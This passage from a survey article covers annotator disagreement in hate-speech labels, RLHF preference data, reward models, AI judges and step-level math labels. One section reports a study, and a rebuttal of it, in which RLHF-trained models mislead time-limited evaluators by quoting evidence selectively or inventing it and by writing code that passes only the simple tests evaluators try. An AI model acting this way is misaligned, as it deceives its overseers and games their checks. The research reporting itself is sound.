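Cross-entropy is an awkward score. Even a perfect prediction scores 0.69 on an evenly split pair and 0 on a unanimous one, so results depend on how much annotators disagreed about the test items. The score can also become very large if a model gives almost no probability to a label that one annotator chose. Nie and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and stays between 0 and 1.

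*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third round of a research contest on learning with disagreement. This round also dropped cross-entropy, and used Manhattan distance for unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for ratings. Wasserstein distance accounts for how far a predicted rating is from the annotators' ratings. If every annotator gives a 4, a confident prediction of 5 has a distance of 1, and a confident prediction of 1 has a distance of 3. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The table compares the lowest distance on each dataset with the result of always predicting the most common distribution in the training data.

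| Dataset | Most common distribution | Best system | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.518 | 0.422 | 19% |
| Sarcasm | 1.170 | 0.746 | 36% |
| Sentence inference (VariErr) | 0.595 | 0.233 | 61% |
| Paraphrase | 3.231 | 0.983 | 70% |

The contest also had a track for predicting each annotator's answers. The top three systems overall each worked out the distribution of answers from such predictions.

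In the two datasets with the largest reductions, the same four annotators labeled every item and wrote reasons for their labels, and the leading systems used those reasons. A reason often reveals the label it supports, so these results may overstate how well a system could predict disagreement from the sentences alone. One team instead had a language model write 128 explanations for each VariErr pair and measured how much their meanings differed. Its score, a distance of 0.308, was not significantly worse than the best.

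A low distance means that a model's probabilities resemble the votes. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* points out that this is different from making good decisions. The votes can also be wrong. The contest used the VariErr labels from the first round, before the annotators reviewed their reasons. They later did not approve 221 of their own 1,933 answers, so to get a perfect score, a system would have had to predict many of their mistakes.

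## Offensive language: labels that depend on who is asked

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* points out that the meaning of "I hate boomers" is clear, but people differ over whether boomers are a possible target of hate speech. Their answer depends on whom they think the category should protect. An annotator can't settle this by looking more closely, the way they usually can when deciding whether a photograph contains a dog.

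Social media companies train filters on such labels, so the labels can also determine whose speech gets removed. Annotators seem to take the consequences of a label into account. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged the same material under two questions, for example whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. They were less willing to say that someone had broken a rule than to say that the banned features were present.

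### Annotators' beliefs and identities

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five contained swearing, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five were prejudiced against Black people, including one that began "Where is white history month?" The annotators then answered questions about their attitudes. The table shows how those attitudes correlated with their average ratings of the five anti-Black posts.

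| Annotator's attitude | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for unrestricted speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Scores for racist beliefs therefore account for about a third of the variation in people's ratings of how racist these posts were, and politics for about a fifth. The link with racist beliefs is unsurprising, because the scale measures resentment of racial minorities and some of the posts express it. Most of the variation remains among people with similar scores or the same politics.

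Annotators' race predicted their ratings much less strongly. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59. The gap is 0.30 times the typical spread of ratings within a group. If the ratings in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen Black annotator would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The two groups' ratings of the posts in African American English did not differ detectably.

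In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six annotators per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. This time, conservatives also found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

Sap and colleagues then tested whether a filter can inherit such views by comparing the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of the other annotators. This is weak evidence, since the difference narrowly missed statistical significance and the researchers describe the comparison as a pilot study.

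### A hundred opinions on each conversation

Most datasets have too few annotators per item to compare groups. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups to judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They excluded 19 raters for poor work. The remaining 104 each judged every conversation on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. A conversation counted as unsafe for a rater who answered "yes" to any question.

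Just over 60% of the resulting ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". The counting rule makes "unsafe" ratings more likely. Someone who mistakenly answered "yes" to each question 1% of the time, independently, would rate 15% of harmless conversations "unsafe".

In-house safety experts also labelled every conversation. Their label differed from the raters' majority label in 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". The experts write the guidelines for other raters, so they may have applied company policy more strictly. But experts aren't always stricter. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, cites research by Waseem in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did.

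The ratings don't divide neatly by ethnic group. On a standard reliability measure, Latino raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did. But measured by the share of a group that chose its most popular answer, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. Aroyo and colleagues also say they need better ways to separate sincere differences from mistakes. One of their grounds for excluding a rater was giving every conversation the same label, which someone who sincerely found nothing unsafe could also do.

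### Asking for an opinion or imposing a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that a project should decide in advance whether to collect annotators' own views. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give those views, so the dataset works like a survey. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one specified view, whether or not they share it.

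To compare descriptive and prescriptive labeling, the researchers divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but was given only a short definition of hate speech.

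| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

A short definition produced no more agreement than asking for opinions. The published figures imply that the groups called similar shares of the posts hateful (about 21%, 17% and 20%), so the main effect of the detailed guidelines was to make people agree on which posts were hateful.

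As with the Mars craters, agreement among annotators doesn't show that the labeling rule is right. *AHA-Memes* (2026), a dataset of 5,000 Arabic memes, required annotators to label an insult "not hateful" unless it targeted a protected category of people. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.91 on whether a meme was hateful, but a platform that bans all personal abuse would need the opposite label for some of these memes.

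Prescriptive labels suit a company that has to apply a written policy consistently. The rule is also visible, so outsiders can challenge it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline they applied to each item. Descriptive labels suit a researcher studying how opinions differ, or a developer who wants to know how many users would object to a decision. They need far more annotators, often dozens or hundreds per item, and low agreement is no longer a sign of poor work. Röttger and colleagues think most datasets fall between the two, with guidelines too loose to impose a rule and too few annotators to survey opinion.

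Rules can't cover everything. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines, according to a 2021 leak that Röttger and colleagues cite, and even legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Agreement falls when annotators have more to decide. In *IRON-Meme* (2026), three annotators with an extensive codebook chose from 38 social and political identities for each meme, then assigned each chosen identity a role in the story. They agreed fully on only 31% of the memes. Some projects split a disputed category into separate labels. *Beyond Hate* (2026) relabelled 2,030 memes from an existing dataset for incivility and intolerance separately, so a meme can be rude without counting as intolerant.

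### Weak and strong perspectivism

Perspectivism is the view that a dataset should reflect its annotators' different judgements instead of treating them as deviations from one correct label. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile distinguish two forms in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. Weak perspectivism gathers many people's judgements but may then combine them into one label. Strong perspectivism keeps all the labels and uses them to train or test the model.

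The weak form is easy to satisfy. Cabitza and colleagues count a meeting that ends in a single decision as the weak form, as long as everyone could express an opinion, so the retina specialists' discussions and the Serengeti votes would both qualify. The strong form changes what a model has to learn. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) recommends the strong form for evaluative questions such as toxicity and the weak form for factual ones. Using the strong form on factual questions risks treating mistakes as perspectives.

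*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers handle disagreement. It covers 346 papers in which annotation was a substantial part of the work, selected from 30,897 published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. It concludes that the field still mostly treats disagreement as noise. It also describes paid annotators who give the answer they think the client wants, because an unusual answer could cost them money. Another concern is the growing practice of having people check labels that a model has proposed, which carries the same risk as the suggestions in ReImageNet.

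The reviewers identified these patterns by reading, so the patterns don't show how common each practice is. The reviewers also based their guiding questions on the assumption that combining labels erases nuance. About three quarters of the selected papers came from three conferences on human–computer interaction, collaborative work and fairness, and only 18 came from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The review is therefore better evidence of the problems researchers have described than of what most developers do.

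### Predicting each annotator's answer

A soft label records that one annotator in three objected to a comment, but not which one. Models with one output per annotator keep that information. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, explain and test a design that Davani and colleagues published in 2022:

1. A shared language model converts each comment into a list of numbers.
2. Each annotator has a separate small output layer, which uses those numbers to predict that person's label.
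3. During training, a comment adjusts the shared model and only the output layers of the people who labelled it.
4. For a new comment, the model predicts every annotator's label. The user can keep these predictions separate, turn them into proportions or take a majority vote.

Jury learning, from Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, lets the user choose whose predicted judgements count:

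1. The model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a comment.
2. The user decides who should be on the jury, for example by reserving six of twelve seats for women.
3. For a new comment, the program randomly picks annotators who fit the seats and predicts their ratings.
4. It averages the jury's ratings, repeats the draw with other jurors and reports the median of the averages. If five juries average 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2 and 3.0, the result is 2.1, so one unusual jury has little influence.

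The system also shows how the jurors' predicted decisions differ. Cabitza and colleagues list jury learning among methods that improved accuracy by learning individual labels as well as the consensus. But the choice of jury is meaningful only if the model can predict the jurors' answers.

Bazaid and Zubiaga tested how much individual labels help, using 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. Their guidelines described eight types of sexism and five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist, but they still disagreed on 34% of the comments.

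Carelessness probably explains little of this. Each annotator was right on at least 95% of hidden test items with clear answers, and when comments came up again in a later session, they gave the same label 93% of the time on average. Yet the share of comments they called sexist ranged from 32% to 55%.

The researchers trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels and on individual labels. The three methods predicted the majority label almost equally well, with average F1 scores between 0.751 and 0.755. The average Manhattan distance from the annotators' votes was 0.508 with majority labels, 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with individual labels, but only five of the 16 separate comparisons showed a clear change, and one of those was for the worse. This was a limited test of learning from individuals because each comment had only three annotators.

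They also showed GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, eight of a particular annotator's labels and asked it to imitate that person. This predicted the labels of the Saudi and Egyptian annotators better than simply asking the model whether a comment was sexist, but it predicted those of the Moroccan annotators worse.

### What majority labels hide

On the combined test set, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.799 against the majority labels and AraBERT, one of the trained Arabic models, scored 0.771. Their scores were similar, but they made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments as sexist. One researcher sorted 89 comments that it had wrongly flagged and both Arabic models had classified correctly. Of these, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, such as that Muslim women must wear the hijab, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of the 35 "not sexist". The Arabic models more often missed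 sexism without open insults, such as a comment that a wife's duty is to obey and raise the children. A company that compared only the scores wouldn't know that GPT-5.6 Terra would remove more religious discussion and AraBERT would leave up more sexism.

Some of these mistakes count as mistakes only when judged against the majority label. The errors examined included 19 derogatory generalisations about women that the majority had labelled "not sexist". One of the three annotators had called 14 of them sexist, so a model that flagged those 14 agreed with that person. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 83% to 85% of the time with the two Moroccan annotators who called more than half the test comments sexist, but 73% of the time with the one who called 35% of them sexist.

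Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, also found that scores on questions annotators agree on can mislead. Annotators answered five questions about each of 300 TikTok posts that the platform had removed. They agreed well on whether a post was political (Krippendorff's alpha 0.81) but much less on whether it was intolerant (0.48). Ruiz and colleagues scored models against the majority label on high-agreement questions and against the proportion of "yes" votes on low-agreement ones. The largest Qwen model did best overall on the high-agreement questions, but on intolerance a model about a tenth of its size came closer to the proportion of "yes" votes, with a mean squared error of 0.12 compared with 0.20.

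The researchers suggest that training larger models to follow instructions may make them overconfident. But the smaller Qwen model might answer "no" more often, which would bring it closer to the votes if few people found the posts intolerant. The smaller model missed 28% of the political posts, while the largest model missed 5%.

### Objections and replies

A filter must either remove a comment or leave it up, however many opinions its developers have collected. Fleisig and colleagues accept this, but argue that people can live under common rules without agreeing on them, and that developers should state how they turn many views into one decision. Individual labels also let a platform check who would object to the decision. Sending only disputed comments to human moderators would be useful, but the models in Bazaid and Zubiaga's study couldn't reliably find them. The best model scored a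 disputed comment above an undisputed one 67% of the time, compared with about 60% for a simple method based on word counts.

Another objection is that demographic categories predict individuals' judgments poorly, and the small effect of race in Sap and colleagues' study supports it. Fleisig and colleagues cite further research in which age, gender, education and sexual orientation, each taken alone, did little to predict disagreement about hate speech. They suggest asking annotators about things closer to the task, such as their social media use and whether they consider toxic content a problem, which predicted labels much better. They would still recruit people from many backgrounds, because a group's views should count even if its members often agree with everyone else. Sirotkina adds that the relevant social divisions can differ between images, so a fixed list of groups may miss them.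 These replies support collecting better information about annotators but weaken the case for choosing juries by race or gender alone.

Keeping every view can also keep errors and prejudice. A soft label for an anti-Black post gives weight to annotators who see nothing wrong with it because they share its prejudice. Fleisig and colleagues recommend testing whether annotators repeat their own answers, and setting explicit limits on acceptable disagreement. For a painting of a bird, those limits might allow "painting" and "bird" but not "cat". Repeating questions won't catch a prejudiced annotator who answers consistently. Excluding such views therefore requires a moral judgement about which ones are acceptable, and a project that makes this judgement gives up some of its neutrality between perspectives.

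Choosing the panel is a political decision. A filter that copied the strictest of Bazaid and Zubiaga's three Moroccan annotators would flag 55% of the Moroccan comments, while one that copied the most lenient would flag 33%. Perspectivists reply that a majority vote also depends on who is on the panel, a choice that usually nobody discussed. American workers on Mechanical Turk are disproportionately white and young, and Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence that combined labels agree disproportionately with white annotators. They suggest that everyone in a community should help set its norms, but that people with medical training should answer medical questions.

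This is a good argument for making the choice openly, but it doesn't establish who should make it. Jury learning lets whoever operates the system choose the jury, so an operator could try several and keep the one whose verdicts it prefers. Publishing the jury's make-up would let outsiders see the choice, but they would still need a way to contest it.

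## Preference judgements used to train AI assistants

Developers of AI assistants also rely on a panel's opinions, but their annotators compare answers instead of sorting comments into categories. An annotator reads a request, such as "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?", and two replies, in this case one of 356 words and one of 53. The annotator then picks the better reply, and that choice is used as the label.

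Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices in two stages. Developers first train a reward model on them to score replies to requests. They then let the assistant write new replies and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody reads most of these replies, so the assistant also learns any mistakes the reward model has picked up from the annotators.

### From choices to scores

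Annotators only choose between replies, so the scores have to come from somewhere else. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the predicted probability that an annotator chooses A is 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. The training loss for each choice is the negative natural log of the predicted probability of that choice. In both examples, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more.

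Suppose that three of five annotators prefer A and two prefer B. As with soft labels, training on all five votes moves P towards 0.6, which corresponds to a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With only the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, though in practice the gap is limited because the same model has to score many other pairs.

Even when all the votes are kept, a score gap of 0.41 could mean either that everyone finds A slightly better and some people picked B by accident, or that 60% strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. In both cases A has the higher score, so an assistant trained purely to maximise its score would always give A. Developers usually limit how far training can move the assistant from its original behaviour, which reduces this effect.

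### Agreement in the early datasets

OpenAI tested the method on summaries before applying it to general requests with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. On the pairs that enough annotators had judged, they also agreed with OpenAI's researchers 72% of the time, and a vote of three annotators raised this to 77%. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, and on about 95% of those they had discussed.

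These figures fit a simple model in which everyone picks the better summary 83% of the time and makes independent mistakes. Two people would then agree 72% of the time, and a vote of three would match a researcher 78% of the time. If people had instead been unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, voting would not have raised agreement. At least some of the disagreement was therefore noise around a shared preference.

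Anthropic's crowdworkers compared pairs of replies for helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 computer science students relabel 720 of these pairs, two students per pair. The two students gave the same answer (first reply, second reply or no preference) for 59% of pairs (kappa 0.40) and picked opposite replies for 19%.

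The students also rated each reply separately on a scale of 1 to 5. A student's two ratings implied the same preference as their direct choice only 60% of the time. The pairs that students disagreed on most were mostly different in the two formats, so Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on how the question is asked than on the pair itself.

### Specialists, finer scales and written reasons

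Newer projects choose annotators more carefully and ask them for more than a single choice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 people. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for programming and fluency for other languages. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, and explained their judgement in one or two sentences. They could search the internet but not use a language model.

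The weighted kappa was 0.89, far higher than in the early datasets. But Wang and colleagues calculated it after keeping only the three ratings per pair that agreed most and discarding pairs on which even those three were far apart. Suppose five annotators give −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3, where positive numbers favour the second reply. The filter keeps the last three, so a 60–40 split becomes a clear preference. For HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset from the same company, a study that restored the discarded ratings found a weighted kappa of 0.39. A related set of direct comparisons, filtered in the same way as the new one, had a weighted kappa of 0.88. The two figures come from different rating tasks, but filtering probably explains much of the difference.

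Agreement on unfiltered comparisons has not clearly improved since 2020. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, almost the same rate as OpenAI's annotators in 2020, though on a harder task. Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for a model's accuracy, which seems too low. If each expert independently picks the better report 83% of the time, two experts will agree about 72% of the time. A model that always picks the better report would then match a single expert's label 83% of the time.

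A narrower question can also raise agreement. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 61.65% agreement when annotators gave one overall preference, and 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), annotators compared answers to questions about images, and telling them to focus on major errors and omissions raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75%. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), annotators judged each pair by a stated criterion. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70, but the team dropped 15% of samples because annotators could not reach a consensus.

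Annotators' written reasons let reviewers look for careless work, but they are weak evidence of why someone made a choice. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers secretly swapped the replies after participants had chosen one, then asked them to justify their choice. Of the 50 participants, 39 noticed none of their four swaps. Some participants gave reasons that fitted the reply they had rejected.

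### Why annotators prefer different replies

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two people with a relevant graduate degree and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each MultiPref pair. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different replies and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

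The researchers then read samples of divided pairs and noted the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
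| Factual error or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One unclear request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a type of database). One reply described the server's qualities and the other displayed a command prompt. Annotators also disagreed over whether the assistant should help at all with a request about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Disagreements over safety and refusals are more common in MultiPref partly because it includes requests that Anthropic collected to test harmlessness. Factual errors divide annotators when one notices a mistake and another misses it, or when they disagree about how serious it is.

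Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than mistakes. Their figures are good evidence of how the replies differed, but weaker evidence that the annotators had lasting tastes, because nobody asked them to judge the same replies again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged replies to their own past ChatGPT requests and repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply 51 times (68%). Strong preferences lasted more often (74%) than slight ones (59%).

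In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often invent an opinion when asked for one. They found that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

### How reward models handle divided pairs

A reward model could represent disagreement by giving the two replies similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether standard models do this by measuring how often the score gap was smaller for a pair that divided annotators than for a pair on which they agreed. Random scores would achieve 50%. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels achieved 46% on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, while those trained on every vote achieved 44% and 49%. On MultiPref, training on every vote made the model less confident even about pairs on which annotators agreed, lowering the average predicted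 probability of the higher-scoring reply from 0.79 to 0.67.

The researchers' alternative model predicts a mean score and a spread for each reply, so a reply that some people love and others hate can have a middling mean and a wide spread. It identified divided pairs better than the standard models, at 62% and 58%, and predicted individual choices just as accurately. It is still too unreliable for deciding automatically which pairs need more annotators, but it could help a team choose which to review first.

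### Replies that annotators cannot check

Researchers can't find mistakes that every annotator misses by studying where annotators disagree. OpenAI looked for such mistakes in ChatGPT's training data. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors. Much of its training used code that contractors had deliberately added bugs to, so the correct criticism was known.

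The researchers ran CriticGPT on replies that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. Where it reported a problem, another person reviewed the reply with the criticism in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the problem substantially lowered the reply's rating. In a separate check without criticisms, a second annotator gave "flawless" replies a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only replies that CriticGPT had criticised, so it isn't an error rate for the whole dataset. CriticGPT's criticisms also include problems that don't exist, and they may have persuaded some reviewers. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent problems than it did alone.

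In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of training a model on approval from people who can't check everything. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story or ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often their verdicts were wrong before and after the model was trained with RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Errors before | Errors after |
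|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Story questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers. When the reward was based on similar answers, evaluators approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The trained models quoted evidence selectively or invented it, and wrote programs that passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to try.

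Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models had not received the stories at all, so they could judge answers only by whether they sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. Wen's team replied that the study limited information by design, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

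The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers, since competent developers would try to give both models the text. But Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The disputed reward training also doesn't affect the error rates measured before RLHF. People given three minutes to choose between two answers were already wrong about 40% of the time, so their approval would have been a poor training label. A later section discusses how a model might learn from supervisors weaker than itself.

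Annotators may also reward replies for agreeing with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that this depends on the dataset. Annotators often favoured the more validating reply in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares models. In Community Alignment, where annotators choose among four replies, they picked the single most agreeable one only 5.3% of the time. Anthropic had asked its annotators to judge as if they had written the request, which may have made agreement more welcome. A validating reply can also be the best one if the user is right.

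### Wrong labels in the tests for reward models

Developers test reward models and AI judges on pairs with a known better reply, and these labels can be wrong too. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for errors in seven benchmarks, four of preferences and three of mathematics and science questions. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. Here the "students" were 114 AI models. The probability that a model's answer matches the answer key is

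P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A very weak model matches the key with probability c and a very strong one with probability d. Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from items that stronger models tended to get right. They then fitted the curve to every item twice, with d set to 1 and to 0, and flagged the item if 0 fitted better. With a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.5, a model of ability 1 would match the key 94% of the time if d is 1 and 6% of the time if d is 0. An item on which strong models keep rejecting the official answer therefore gets flagged, while one that is merely hard usually doesn't.

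The method flagged 874 of 19,164 items. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. That 3% still amounts to roughly 550 faulty labels, compared with about 700 among the flagged items. GPT-5.4 judged the labels after reading other models' arguments for and against each one, and people reviewed only the most suspicious items. If strong models share a misconception, both the flag and the judgement could be wrong. A simpler ranking, by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the official answer, did nearly as well on the 200 most suspicious items (91.5% mislabelled, compared with 95%).

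The errors had three main sources:

- **Mechanical rules.** Some benchmarks label a reply "better" because of how someone produced it. RM-Bench, for example, pairs a very short correct reply with a detailed one containing a deliberate error, but the short reply may be so thin that the other is still more useful. Older AI judges also made mistakes. In one item, the official choice wrongly stated that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.
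- **Copied errors.** Mistakes in older datasets reappeared in benchmarks built from them, sometimes in many variants.
- **No single best reply.** Some pairs were equally good or equally bad. In one, which the researchers removed before the analysis, both replies refused to answer "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" because they took it for a question about violence.

One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on some of the same data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. Its high score on them partly reflects errors in their labels, as with the ImageNet classifiers that reproduced wrong labels.

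### Written principles and AI judges

AI judges can also replace the annotators. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two replies according to written principles, and its choices train the reward model. As in prescriptive labelling of hate speech, the judge is supposed to apply a stated rule instead of its own preference. A related approach grades each reply against a list of criteria, as in the medical benchmark described in a later section.

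AI judges agree with each other more often than people do. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of more than 90% among AI annotators and nearly 80% among human annotators. However, AI judges are often trained on similar data, so they may make the same mistakes. On Dsouza and Kovatchev's pairs, AI judges' choices correlated moderately with people's, but the judges agreed little with people about how much better the preferred reply was.

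AI judges can also consistently favour one side of a question on which people disagree. A judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that divided MultiPref's annotators, almost the same as in pairs with high agreement (73.1%). When people disagreed about whether an assistant should comply or refuse, the judge chose the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. For unclear requests, it scored replies that covered several interpretations higher than replies that asked what the user meant, so a developer who prefers clarifying questions would get lower scores for a reasonable choice.

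Users' own preferences are even harder for AI judges to predict. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared replies with and without personal information from their earlier chats. An AI judge with access to the same information predicted their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time and chose the personalised reply much more often than they did.

Combining human and AI labelling may work better than using either alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that AI labelling guided by human examples matched the paper's human-verified labels more often than purely human or purely AI labelling did. But one team produced both the verified labels and the guidance, which may have favoured the combined method.

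Human labels already reflect some of the developer's views. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), OpenAI chose annotators partly for their agreement with its researchers. For *Cheems* (2025), a Chinese preference dataset, annotators discussed their disagreements, and the hardest cases went to the algorithm's developers. Written principles make some of this influence visible to outsiders, who can read and criticise them. But a principle such as "choose the more helpful reply" leaves open how long a reply should be and what to do when helpfulness conflicts with safety. In such cases, the judge model's choice depends on its own training, which may include the preferences of annotators hired for an earlier model.

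## Mathematical reasoning: labelling every step of a solution

A mathematics problem usually has one correct final answer, so a program can check a model's answer without human preferences. But a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Julia's leaking boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet she rows. She rows 20 feet in 16 seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away. How much water is in the boat when she arrives? The table shows a language model's solution, slightly shortened.

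| Step | Step label |
|---|---|
| Julia rows 20/16 = 1.25 feet per second | Correct |
| The shore is 64 × 1.25 = 80 feet away | Correct |
| For every 10 feet, the boat takes in 2/10 = 0.2 litres | Wrong |
| Over 80 feet, it takes in 1.6 litres | Wrong |
| Final answer: 16 | Matches the answer key |

The model wrote that the boat takes in 0.2 litres per ten feet, but the correct rate is 0.2 litres per foot. It then made a mistake in the multiplication, and its final answer of 16 litres doesn't follow from the line before, although it is correct. An answer label would therefore mark the whole solution as correct, whereas labelling each step separately also records where the reasoning failed.

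Developers can train a reward model on either kind. An answer-trained model learns to predict whether a solution ends in the right answer, which takes only an answer key. A step-trained model learns to predict whether each step is correct, and somebody first has to read the steps. (Researchers call the two outcome and process reward models.)

### A small difference, then a larger one

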